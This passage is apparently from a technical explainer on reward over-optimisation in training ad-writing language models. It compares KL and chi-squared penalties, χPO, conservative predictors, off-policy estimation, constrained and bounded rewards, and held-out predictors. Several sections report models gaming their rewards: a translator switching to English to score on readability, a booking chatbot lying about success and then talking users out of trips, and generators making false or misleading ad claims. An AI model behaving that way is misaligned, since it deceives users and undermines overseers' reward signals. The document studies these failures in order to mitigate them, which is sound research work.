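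A rare text makes up half the output when its score leads the rest by about β × log(1/reference probability). That lead is 9.2β for a text the reference model writes once in 10,000 times, and 115β for gibberish it would write once in 10⁵⁰ times. The KL penalty is therefore good at keeping ads grammatical and on topic, but much worse at limiting the effect of the predictor's errors about ordinary phrases. For example, if the reference model puts "free shipping" in 10% of its ads and the predictor overrates those ads by one point, their share rises to 45% when β is 0.5.

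The formula also treats a deserved lead in score the same as a mistaken one. A brilliant ad with the same reference probability and score as the freak text would also get 1.5%. Raising β to suppress errors also suppresses real improvements, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted much like early stopping.

If the scores are heavy-tailed, the formula fails because the weights add up to infinity however large β is. A fixed cap on the KL divergence may not help. Kwa and colleagues expect the allowed divergence to go almost entirely toward rare texts with extreme scores rather than better writing.

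### A penalty that grows faster

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare texts more heavily than KL. It is the average, over texts the generator now writes, of

(current probability / reference probability) − 1

KL uses the logarithm of the same ratio. A text that has become 10,000 times as probable contributes 9,999 to the chi-squared average but only 9.2 to the KL average.

With a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence, the best generator multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises in a straight line with the score, instead of exponentially. This is what happens to the freak text:

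| β | Share with KL penalty | Share with chi-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.035% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 0.26% |

The same β doesn't give the same penalty strength in the two columns, but setting β too small clearly does less harm with the chi-squared penalty. That penalty also suppresses the brilliant ad more.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive their version of the penalty from a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between predicted and true reward on the reference model's texts, and measure both gains in standard deviations over those texts. Then

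true gain ≥ [predicted gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)] / r

Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the predicted score minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the divergence. The penalty's weight is √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the predicted score, which is 0.86 standard deviations if r is 0.51 (the earlier estimate for AdLlama) and 0.44 if r is 0.9. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that the penalty keeps the generator closer to the reference model when the correlation is weak. A company would have to measure r by running some ads written by the reference model.

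The guarantee is conservative. Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With r at 0.51 and normally distributed scores, the best of three drafts has a predicted gain of 0.85 standard deviations and a guaranteed true gain of 0.15. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.03 for the best of five, and with six or more drafts no gain is guaranteed. By the earlier estimate, which assumed independent errors, the best of 30 would still gain about one standard deviation. The guarantee is much lower because it covers the worst pattern of errors consistent with the correlation.

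Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a chatbot, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty gave 16.81, and with the chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians of five runs, each at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the typical spread between KL runs (0.27), so nearly all of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. But the chi-squared penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, which is useful to an advertiser who can't see the true reward while tuning.

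For a system that sends a customer a series of messages, it may matter whether the penalty compares only the messages or also the customer's situation when each one is sent. In a simulation of insulin treatment, researchers rewarded a policy for saving money, while the true reward was the patient's health. Penalising unusual doses left patients no better off than under the base policy, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous blood-sugar levels. Penalising unusual combinations of dose and blood-sugar level reduced the harm score by about a third. The two kinds of penalty do not differ in this way for a single ad.

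### How much evidence covers a generator

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a statistical reason for using chi-squared divergence. Adding 1 to the divergence gives the coverage coefficient, which measures how poorly texts from the reference model cover what another generator writes. If a generator writes half its ads in a style that makes up 0.1% of the reference model's output, the coefficient is about 250. Judging that generator accurately takes far more data than judging one that resembles the reference model.

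Without a suitable penalty, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered generator that training could produce, since any of them might wrongly score well. With a chi-squared penalty, it depends only on how well the data cover the generator the company hopes to match. Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty is too weak to give that guarantee. They conclude that over-optimisation comes partly from the training method, not just from thin data.

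Their own method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO scores a text by β × log(ratio), with the same ratio of current to reference probability as above, χPO uses

β × [ratio + log(ratio)]

When β is 1, DPO has to make a text 148 times as probable to give it a 5-point lead over another text whose probability hasn't changed. χPO has to make it only about 4.5 times as probable, so a mistaken preference does much less damage.

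The guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the texts in the training pairs. Human advertisers wrote AdLlama's.

### Words the log does not support

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measures closeness to the predictor's training texts instead. Its predictor has two outputs. One scores the text, and the other estimates which words would come next in the texts that the predictor learned from. A word is "supported" if this second output gives it a probability above zero. (Language models hardly ever output exactly zero, so a working system needs a cut-off.)

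During PPO training, the method replaces the critic's estimate for a partly written text with the lowest possible value as soon as the generator adds an unsupported word. Otherwise, it leaves the estimate unchanged. If logged ads continue "Get 20% off" with "today" or "your first order", a generator that writes "Get 20% off gravity" gets the minimum value from "gravity" on, however high the predictor scores the finished ad. A generator that chooses between the two usual endings is still trained on the full difference in their scores. A KL penalty would constrain the generator in both cases.

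The paper tests whether support marks where the predictor is reliable. It pairs answers written during training with answers from the initial model, and uses a gold model based on Llama 3 8B to decide which is better. The predictor agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers were fully supported, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1% when they weren't.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter generator against predictors of three sizes. With the new method, the gold score kept rising for all three sizes and ended higher than with any alternative. Most alternatives, including ensembles of four predictors, over-optimised, and unsupported words became much more common as they did. The new method also let the generator move further from the initial model without over-optimising than the KL penalty did at any strength tested.

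This seems to suit advertising, because a company can train the second output on its logged ads. It could flag a third urgent phrase in an ad if no logged ad has more than two. It would not flag "free shipping", even where the log overstates the phrase's effect, because the phrase is common in logged ads and therefore supported. The paper warns that a new kind of prompt may have no supported answers, and an unfamiliar product could cause the same problem.

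### Training the predictor to be pessimistic

A company can also build the caution into the predictor. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, look for inputs that a half-trained predictor overrates and lower their scores before training continues. The predictor learns by minimising

½ × average (prediction − recorded result)² + α × (average prediction on optimised inputs − average prediction on logged inputs)

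The first term is ordinary fitting. To find the optimised inputs for the second term, the training program starts from logged inputs and changes them in 50 steps, each in the direction that raises the current prediction most. Fitting then lowers the predictions for these optimised inputs. It also raises the predictions for the logged inputs, so that the predictor doesn't end up predicting too low for every input.

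The effect is easiest to see if the predictor can set a separate score for each type of text. The minimum is then at

prediction = average recorded result − α × (share of optimised texts / share of log − 1)

Suppose headlines in capitals make up 1% of the log but 20% of the optimised texts, and α is 0.01 percentage points of CTR. The predictor then lowers its estimate for them by 0.19 percentage points, for example from 3.40% to 3.21%. Its estimate doesn't change for a type of headline that has the same share in the log and the optimised texts. Averaged over the optimised texts, the reduction is α times their chi-squared divergence from the log. This adjustment is therefore closely related to the penalty on the generator, but uses the log in place of the reference model.

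The method is a one-step version of conservative Q-learning, which learns sequences of decisions from recorded data. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. Conservative Q-learning lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. For an ad, the prompt is the situation, the text is the action and the predicted score is the Q-value.

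Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, and the true function meets several smoothness assumptions, the average prediction for optimised inputs is no higher than their true average. An α larger than necessary keeps the optimiser too close to the logged data, so the training program adjusts α to hold the gap between the average predictions for optimised and logged inputs below a set limit.

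The tests covered seven design problems, including superconductors, robot bodies, proteins and DNA, but not text. The method's average score was 0.985 on a scale that makes the tasks comparable, against 0.852 for the next best method, which optimised the mean of an ensemble. The advantage came from the problems with continuous inputs. The protein and DNA problems are the closest to text because their inputs are sequences of symbols, and on these the method did about as well as optimising an ordinary predictor. On one DNA task it scored 0.945, against 0.977 for the ordinary predictor.

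An advertiser could adapt the idea by using the generator's latest drafts as the optimised inputs. The predictor would learn to score drafts lower relative to logged ads where the drafts differed greatly from those ads. This would lower the scores of good new drafts as well as bad ones. The advertiser would also have to refit the predictor as the generator changed, because the predictor would lower scores only for the kinds of drafts it had been trained on.

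### Pairs from an unknown source

An advertiser who trains on pairs of tested ads usually doesn't know how probable each ad was, because copywriters, agencies and earlier software wrote them, and no model can reproduce that mixture. χPO and similar methods then lose their guarantees. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) offers a method called PEPO that keeps a guarantee.

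PEPO divides the pairs into separate subsets and trains a generator on each with a cautious form of DPO. It then combines them by giving each text a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the generators gives it. (A correction, left out here, puts the generators on a common scale.) Take two texts and three generators:

| Text | Three probabilities | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
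| A | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Averaging would favour B, which only one generator likes. PEPO writes A three times as often as B.

The system can't list every possible text to rescale these probabilities, but it can still sample from the combination. It draws a text from the first generator and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by the first generator's value. This probability is 75% for A and about 3% for B. The system draws again after each rejection, so prompts take longer when the generators disagree.

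The cautious form of DPO shrinks preferences most when they rest on few comparisons. The theoretical version treats the preferred text in each pair as if it had lost two more comparisons. This lowers text A's estimated lead over text B, measured in log-odds, from 1.10 to 0 if A won 3 of 4 comparisons, but only to 1.08 if A won 300 of 400.

Barla and colleagues prove that the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the pairs cover the generator it has to match, and not on how well they cover every possible generator. The proof requires some strong assumptions:

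- The numbers of prompts and texts are finite, and the model can set each text's probability independently.
- People choose between texts according to the Bradley-Terry model, with bounded rewards.
- Both texts in each pair come from the same distribution, although nobody has to know what it is.

The first assumption is far from how language models work, since changing one text's probability changes many others. The bound on the data needed also grows with the square of the number of possible texts, which makes it enormous for free writing. Barla and colleagues call a guarantee for general models with an unknown data source the most important open question.

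PEPO did better in their experiments than the theory requires. They trained on a public set of comparisons between answers from many language models, some proprietary. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot answers, ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose and then dropped over several passes through the data. PEPO's win rate, with two or three subsets, rose and levelled off. The highest it reached was 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. PEPO's figures come from a faster approximation that combines the generators one token at a time.

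Using more subsets worsened the results for two of the models, because each generator had less data. The generators would also share the errors in the log, just as an ensemble of predictors fitted to one log does.

### Reweighting logged clicks

Off-policy learning estimates how a new system would perform from records of an old one. With importance weighting, it needs no predictor. If the old system recorded how probable each text was when it chose it, the new generator's CTR is estimated by the average over impressions of

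click × (new probability / old probability)

Suppose an old system randomly showed wording A on 90% of 10,000 impressions and wording B on the other 10%, and B got 40 clicks. For a generator that always writes B, each record of B has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and each record of A has a weight of 0. The estimate is 40 × 10 / 10,000, or 4%, which is B's actual CTR.

If the old system had shown B on only 0.1% of impressions, the log would contain about ten records of it, most likely with no clicks, and the estimate would be 0%. A single click would count 1,000 times and raise the estimate to 10%. The method is right on average but can be far off in any one log. Training a generator on such estimates would favour whichever rare texts happened to get a click.

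*Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (Arnold, Chang and Kalai, 2017) applied the method to text. The system suggested the next six words to people writing restaurant reviews, and the reward was the number of words accepted. Every weight was clipped at 10 to control the variance. In the example above, this would limit the estimate from one lucky click to 0.1%. Clipping makes the estimates too low for texts that the old system rarely wrote, so it also discourages the new model from moving far from the old one.

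The researchers collected almost 30,000 suggestions from 74 writers and fitted a simple model with adjustable preferences for features such as long words. On held-out records, the new model's estimated reward was higher than the old system's for every reasonable clipping limit. These are offline estimates, since nobody wrote reviews with the new model. In a separate simulation, where the researchers could measure the true reward, the clipped estimates were consistently below it.

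Full ads are much harder than six-word phrases because the weights multiply across words. If a new generator makes each word 50% more probable than before, a six-word text has a weight of about 11, and a 30-word ad has a weight of about 190,000.

### Rarely shown ads

Many advertising logs don't record the probability of showing each ad, because the old system always showed the ad it ranked first. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) estimates these probabilities from how often each ad appeared on each web page. If a page showed one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, the method treats this as a random choice between the two. That is reasonable only if Monday's and Tuesday's visitors are alike.

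The method divides each click by the estimated frequency with which the ad was shown on that page, or by a minimum τ if the frequency is lower. For example, if an ad with a CTR of 4% appeared on 0.1% of visits to a page and τ is 5%, its clicks count for a fiftieth of what they should, and its estimated CTR is 0.08%. The method can badly undervalue a rarely shown ad, but if the frequencies are accurate, it does not overvalue one on average, so an optimiser has much less to exploit.

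Strehl and colleagues tried this on a month of real data with about 880,000 ads. They trained a click predictor that gave extra weight to rarely shown ads, and used it to choose only among ads that had already appeared on the same page. With τ at 1%, the estimated CTR was 1.93%, compared with 1.54% for a random choice among the same ads. When they used an ordinary predictor to choose among all the ads, the estimate was 0. The method gives no credit to ads that never appeared on a page, so the estimate could have been 0 even if some of the choices were excellent. But the researchers inspected the chosen ads and found them implausible. This is an early example, with real ad clicks, of optimisation selecting for a predictor's errors.

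### Credit for similar sentences

Counting how often an ad appeared doesn't work for a generator that rarely writes the same sentence twice. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how often the old and new systems write something similar. Suppose the new system writes "Free returns for 30 days" 50 times as often as the old one, but writes sentences close to it only 3 times as often. A logged click on that sentence then gets a weight of about 3 instead of 50.

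A mathematical function called a kernel measures similarity, so that sentences count for more when their numerical representations are closer together. A wide kernel keeps the weights small and the estimates stable, but it mixes sentences that people respond to differently. For example, "free returns" and "free delivery" may be close together but have quite different effects on sales. A narrow kernel avoids this error but brings back the large weights.

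Kiyohara and colleagues train a small model that picks a prompt for each user, such as a word describing a genre, and a frozen language model writes the text. An advertiser could use the same arrangement to choose between stressing price and stressing quality. Keeping the language model frozen limits how strange the output can become, but also how much the text can improve.

In a synthetic test with 1,000 possible prompts, the method did better with 500 records than any alternative did with 8,000. The alternatives included a learned predictor and ordinary importance weighting. A second test used Mistral 7B to write personalised film descriptions, with 1,000 prompts and 50,000 records. The method improved on descriptions written without a chosen prompt by about five times as much as the alternatives did on average. The rewards came from a model fitted to film ratings, not from real clicks.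 The test shows that the method can handle a large number of prompts, but real clicks are much rarer and noisier than these rewards.

### Good texts that nobody has shown

Keeping the generator close to the logged data can also keep it from finding better ads. Suppose every ad in a log lists prices and discounts, but a short story about the product would sell twice as much. A KL or chi-squared penalty keeps such stories rare if the reference model seldom writes them. Behaviour-supported training gives them the lowest possible value, and a conservative predictor lowers their predicted value. Importance weighting can't estimate their value because the log contains no clicks on stories. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator can't detect a very good policy if the log contains little evidence about it.

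This limit is unavoidable without new data, because nothing in the log distinguishes the story from a freak text with the same predicted score. At best, these methods find the most effective ads among those that the log or the reference model covers well. For a large platform with millions of varied ads, those may include most of the ads worth finding. A small advertiser whose past ads are all similar would gain little, and would have to show people some unfamiliar ads to learn more.

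Staying close to the log also offers little protection against misleading text. If many ads in the log truthfully offer free shipping, a generator can produce the same claim for a seller who charges for delivery and still stay close to the log.

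## Extra rewards and hard limits

Keeping a generator close to the log won't stop it from making false promises, so companies also reward qualities that predicted conversions don't measure. At Baidu, Wang and colleagues added rewards for length, format, relevance, correctness, compliance and variety.

With all these terms, 94.0% of Baidu's ads passed the platform's automated compliance check, compared with 82.7% for the previous system, which learned from examples and corrected its ads afterwards. Ideally, Wang and colleagues would maximize CTCVR only among ads that meet minimum standards of quality and variety. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they add the standards to the reward instead, which means a high enough predicted CTCVR can outweigh them.

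### Rules and learned judges

A program can count characters, check that brackets match and look for banned words, so the generator can't get an overlong ad past a length check. A company can also apply these checks after training, by discarding any ad that fails and generating another. If 2% of ads are too long, this takes only about 2% more drafts.

Another model usually has to judge relevance, factual correctness and legal compliance, and training also rewards text that this model approves by mistake. Suppose a fact-checking model misses one false claim in 50. If the missed claims share a pattern, such as vague phrases like "shipping on us", training can make that pattern common in the generated text.

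An exact formula can also have loopholes. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability formula assumes that the text is Japanese. One model stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased a sentence in simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability, while a Japanese translation of the same sentence scored 0.40.

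### Sums, constraints and caps

In the earlier example, an honest ad has 20 predicted purchases per 100,000 impressions and an ad with a false claim has 26. Suppose there is a third ad, whose bigger lie raises the prediction to 35, and a checker detects both lies.

A weighted sum adds a fixed bonus for honesty to an ad's predicted purchases. With a bonus of 10, an honest ad with 20 predicted purchases scores 30, which beats a dishonest ad with 26 but loses to one with 35. Any lie that raises predicted purchases by more than 10 still wins, even if the predicted gain is an overestimate.

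A constraint instead limits the share of ads with false claims, say to 1%, and subtracts a penalty λ from each ad that has one. This penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, starts at zero and changes after each batch:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (share of false ads − 1%))

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out an equivalent update for GRPO, though it applies λ to advantages instead of scores. Here is how the bigger lie might fare with a step size of 20 and made-up shares:

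| Batch | Ads with the false claim | λ afterwards | False ad's score | Honest ad's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 8 | 27 | 20 |
| 2 | 51% | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| 3 | 31% | 24 | 11 | 20 |
| 4 | 1% | 24 | 11 | 20 |

After the second batch, the false claim no longer increases the total reward. A larger predicted gain would only delay this, because λ keeps rising as long as the ads break the limit. A very large λ could outweigh the rest of the reward and destabilise training, so *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales the multipliers while still letting one constraint dominate when necessary.

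Once the share of false ads drops below 1%, λ starts to fall. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows λ rising and falling this way in a chatbot trained with a limit on harm. Loosening the limit made the chatbot more helpful but less harmless. In the ad example, false claims raise the total reward again if λ falls below 15, so the share of false ads may hover around the limit. The limit applies to the average over all ads, so a platform could meet it even if every ad for one seller were false.

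A cap limits the reward from predicted conversions. With a cap of 22, both false ads get 22, and an honesty bonus of 3 is enough to put the honest ad ahead with 23. But an honest ad that really would bring 35 purchases also gets only 22 before the bonus, so training does little to steer the generator toward it.

### Why weights are hard to set

GRPO adds the rewards before dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the reward that varies most between drafts dominates, and the weights in the sum can be misleading. Ichihara and colleagues show that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by that of the sum. With equal weights, if predicted purchases have a standard deviation of 5 and relevance scores have a standard deviation of 1, their correlations with the advantage are 0.98 and 0.20.

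MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. In the translation task, an AI judge preferred the output of a Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO over the original model's output only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

Normalising each reward separately also limits how much a false claim can raise an ad's advantage. Suppose one ad in a group of five makes a false claim and has a much higher predicted CTCVR than the other four, which have identical scores. Its advantage is +2 for conversions and −2 for honesty, however large the predicted gain, so any honesty weight above 1 makes the ad less likely. But if all five ads are honest, normalisation scales up the noise in a learned fact-checker's scores until it counts as much as a real lie would.

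Adjusting the weights can fail even after this correction. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar normalisation to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

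An advertiser could give the conversion reward only to ads that pass a fact check. Both false ads would then receive no conversion reward, whatever their predicted purchases. But if all five drafts in a group failed the check, the conversion reward would provide no training signal for that group.

### Adjusting the weights during training

*Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025) tested a method called AW-GRPO on ads from the Japanese company CyberAgent. The generator, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, received product keywords and a character limit and had to write five draft ads for human copywriters. The researchers used 8,400 examples for training and 500 for testing.

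Two of the rewards, BLEU and BLEURT, measured similarity to an expert's ad, and a third measured how much the five ads differed from one another. Four programs checked length, brackets, repeated symbols and the company's remaining rules. Predicted clicks were not part of the reward.

AW-GRPO fits a straight line to the recent values of each of the three main rewards and updates its weight using the slope:

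new weight = old weight × exp(−η × slope)

The method keeps each weight within set bounds and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose all three weights start at one third, and η × slope is 0.2 for variety, 0 for BLEURT and −0.1 for BLEU. The new weights are 0.28 for variety, 0.34 for BLEURT and 0.38 for BLEU, so variety has the smallest weight because it rose fastest.

The violations below are out of 2,500 ads, averaged over three training runs. Variety is the share of distinct word pairs:

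| Method | Too long or short | Bracket errors | Variety | Readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with rule checks | 50 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| AW-GRPO with rule checks | 34 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| AW-GRPO without rule checks | 153 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

GRPO without rule checks is missing from the table because it failed to write five ads for any of the 500 test prompts. Ichihara and Jinnai blame the variety reward, which was averaged over however many ads the generator wrote, so it did not penalise writing fewer. AW-GRPO without the checks failed this way on only about four prompts.

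With the rule checks in place, the advantage of AW-GRPO is less certain. Length violations fell from 2.0% with GRPO to 1.4% with AW-GRPO. The reported p-value of 0.039 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. But the counts varied by only about two between training runs, far less than the gap of 16 between the methods. When the researchers also required the ads to include the keywords, GRPO had 75 length violations and AW-GRPO had 72.

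It is also unclear which method's ads would get more clicks. A click simulator built on a language model picked GRPO's ads in 74.8% of comparisons without the keyword rule, but picked AW-GRPO's ads in 72.2% with the rule. Ichihara and Jinnai did not report a live test.

AW-GRPO would probably reduce the weight on predicted CTCVR if it rose sharply early in training. But it adjusts weights according to how fast each reward changes, regardless of whether the ads meet a standard. If honesty scores rose quickly from a very low level, their weight would fall while many ads were still false.

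### The point where each reward stops helping

A learned reward for relevance or correctness can be over-optimised, just as a conversion predictor can. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, a small early language model, on two rewards at once to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other used a classifier to check whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other measures of wording and variety.

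Training on either reward alone first raised the quality score and then lowered it. The researchers call the reward value at the turning point the proxy point. They fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of values for the two rewards, and this pair differed from the two separate proxy points. When the rewards are correlated, raising one also tends to change the other. An advertiser who finds the best stopping points for relevance and predicted CTCVR separately could therefore set both limits wrongly.

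The paper's best method keeps the generator as close as possible to the reference model while holding each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers on the rewards can become negative, so a reward that overshoots its target starts to count against the text. Another version only requires each reward to reach its target, and did almost as well. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, and the first remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Maximising the rewards up to a ceiling worked less well than either method, apparently because training became unstable.

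For an ad generator, this would mean aiming for a particular predicted CTCVR rather than the highest possible one. But the company would need true outcomes to choose the target. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find theirs, checking the quality score along the way. They also got good results by adjusting the targets within a single run, but that still required repeated checks. Their experiment used a small model, two rewards and no human judges, so it is also far from a modern ad system. The method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* outperformed alternatives that included a version of their approach with a single learned reward model.

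### Rewards that level off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced a fixed cap with a smooth curve. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

reward = σ(score − score of a reference answer)

where the reference model wrote the reference answer to the same prompt. For ads, this is the predicted chance that the new ad beats one from the reference model. Equal scores earn 0.5, a 2-point lead earns 0.88 and a 4-point lead earns 0.98. The second two points therefore add only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for the first two. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so with an honesty bonus of 1, no ad that fails the fact check can outscore one that passes.

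The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter chatbot with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. These are the win rates after one pass through the data, adjusted for answer length:

| Reward | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score from a reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% |
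| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the limit rose with the average score, so higher scores still brought larger rewards. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the score reduced reward hacking. During a second pass through the data, win rates fell for the averaged model and the rescaled score but stayed high for PAR.

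PAR's main benefit is a longer period in which it is safe to stop training. The best saved version of the chatbot was not much better than the best version trained without PAR. Predicted chances of winning above about 0.8 also stopped tracking actual win rates, so even a bounded reward can favour differences that mean little.

The benefit was smaller with GRPO, the method used at Baidu. A Llama model's final win rate was about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, but a Qwen model did slightly better without it (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by stabilising PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO also partly undoes the levelling off, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small differences large again.

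### What the extra terms miss

Suppose a shop charges for delivery on a $30 lamp, and its ad reads "Free shipping on orders over $200". The ad is short, relevant and true, but some hurried readers will think that delivery of the lamp is free. The ad would not violate a constraint on false claims, so λ would not rise, and a cap would only limit how much the confusion adds to the reward. Baidu's risk term also takes meaning into account, so it might catch the ad, but it relies partly on a list of banned words and on patterns from past violations.

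Extra reward terms also can't penalise a flaw nobody has thought of. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is inevitable under strong optimisation, because any reward simplifies a complex goal. Adding a term can also lead the model to a different exploit. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which their booking chatbot lied about its success, the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips.

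Baidu's variety term finds sequences of two to ten words that recur across the generated ads and penalises each use. It can therefore catch an overused phrase such as "free shipping" even if no reviewer has listed it as a bad phrase. But the generator can avoid the penalty by alternating between "free shipping", "no delivery fee" and "we pay the postage". Wang and colleagues plan to add a reward for variety of meaning, which would make this harder.

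## Checking the predictor against real outcomes

A company can also look for the predictor's errors directly by comparing its scores with other evidence about the same texts. The options, from cheapest to most expensive, are to score the texts with a second predictor, have people read them, show some to customers, or keep retraining the predictor on how customers respond.

### A second predictor

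A held-out predictor needs no new data. The company splits its log in two, fits a predictor to each part, trains the generator against the first predictor and holds out the second. A phrase that did well by luck in the first part of the log probably did not in the second, so the held-out predictor is less likely to overrate it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising training score with a falling independent score as the practical signal of over-optimisation.

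Lee and colleagues saw this signal at Meta when they had a language model rewrite ad texts over three rounds. In each round the language model received the current texts in the order of the guiding predictor's scores and tried to beat the best one. The held-out predictor came from experiments by other advertisers. These are the average gains over the first drafts, in Bradley-Terry points:

| Round | Guiding predictor | Held-out predictor | Chance of beating a first draft, by the held-out score |
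| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 54% |

After one round, both scores had risen by about the same amount, so the gain did not depend on quirks of the guiding predictor. In the second round, the guiding score rose by only 0.013, while the held-out score lost more than a third of its first-round gain. The new edits probably exploited errors that only the guiding predictor made. By the third round, the held-out score had lost more than half of that gain. The researchers therefore used a single round in the live system, though they would have chosen two based on the guiding score alone.

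A gap between the two predictors' scores is not enough reason to stop training, because the predictors may use different scales. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests comparing the gap with its value before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example from medical questions, where the reward came from a checklist. An independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score climbed to 72% and the gap grew from 29 points to 44. The gap was already large while the answers were still improving, so only the fall in the independent score showed when to stop.

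Held-out predictors also become less reliable with use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that measures used for early stopping also come under optimisation pressure. Suppose a company uses a held-out predictor to choose among 50 equally good saved copies of its generator, and chance moves each copy's score by about 0.05. The highest-scoring copy's score will be about 0.11 too high. The company would need a third, separate part of the log to get an unbiased score for that copy.

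Splitting the log doesn't remove a flaw that runs through all of it, such as accidental taps that favour long texts. Splitting by advertiser, as Meta did, is stricter than splitting at random, because the data from the fashion brand that made "just landed" look attractive then falls into only one part. Using a different base model should also help, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that predictors with the same pretraining shared more of their errors.

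### Reading the ads

Human readers can spot irrelevance, repetition and false claims that both predictors reward. If a flaw affects 3% of ads, someone who reads 100 random ads has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but the chance falls to 63% if the flaw affects 1%. Reading the highest-scoring ads is probably a better use of the time, because ads the predictor overrates are more likely to be among them.

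Readers are much worse at telling which ads will get clicks. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes email subject lines at Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network. For a post about a petition, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" The alternative was the first words of the post, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's line is more informative and reads better, but its CTR was only 56% of the other's. A language model asked to pick the better line was right 42.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Reviewers should therefore remove bad ads and leave the ranking to customers.

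Language models can do some of the checking for false claims. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu system for longer ad descriptions in which one model compares each draft with the landing page and flags phrases that the page does not support. The generator then revises the draft. The final revision raised a faithfulness score from 0.798 to 0.872, while attractiveness barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.4%. However, the attractiveness figure is itself a predicted CTR, so it cannot show whether customers would find the revised ads as attractive.

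### Letting recipients choose

In their main live test, Lee and colleagues sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. Human writers wrote ten of the versions. The other 40 came from a process that the system ran many times in parallel. In each run, a language model wrote five variants of a human text, the predictor ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. The predictor then ranked all ten, and the top one went to human reviewers.

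The text with the highest predicted score came 43rd, below the average human text. The predictor had ranked the real winner 19th. That email's open rate was 45.1% higher than the best human text's, and five other refined texts also beat the best human one. A shorter list would have lost most of them:

| Texts kept, from the top of the predicted ranking | How many of the six it contains |
| --- | --- |
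| 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 |

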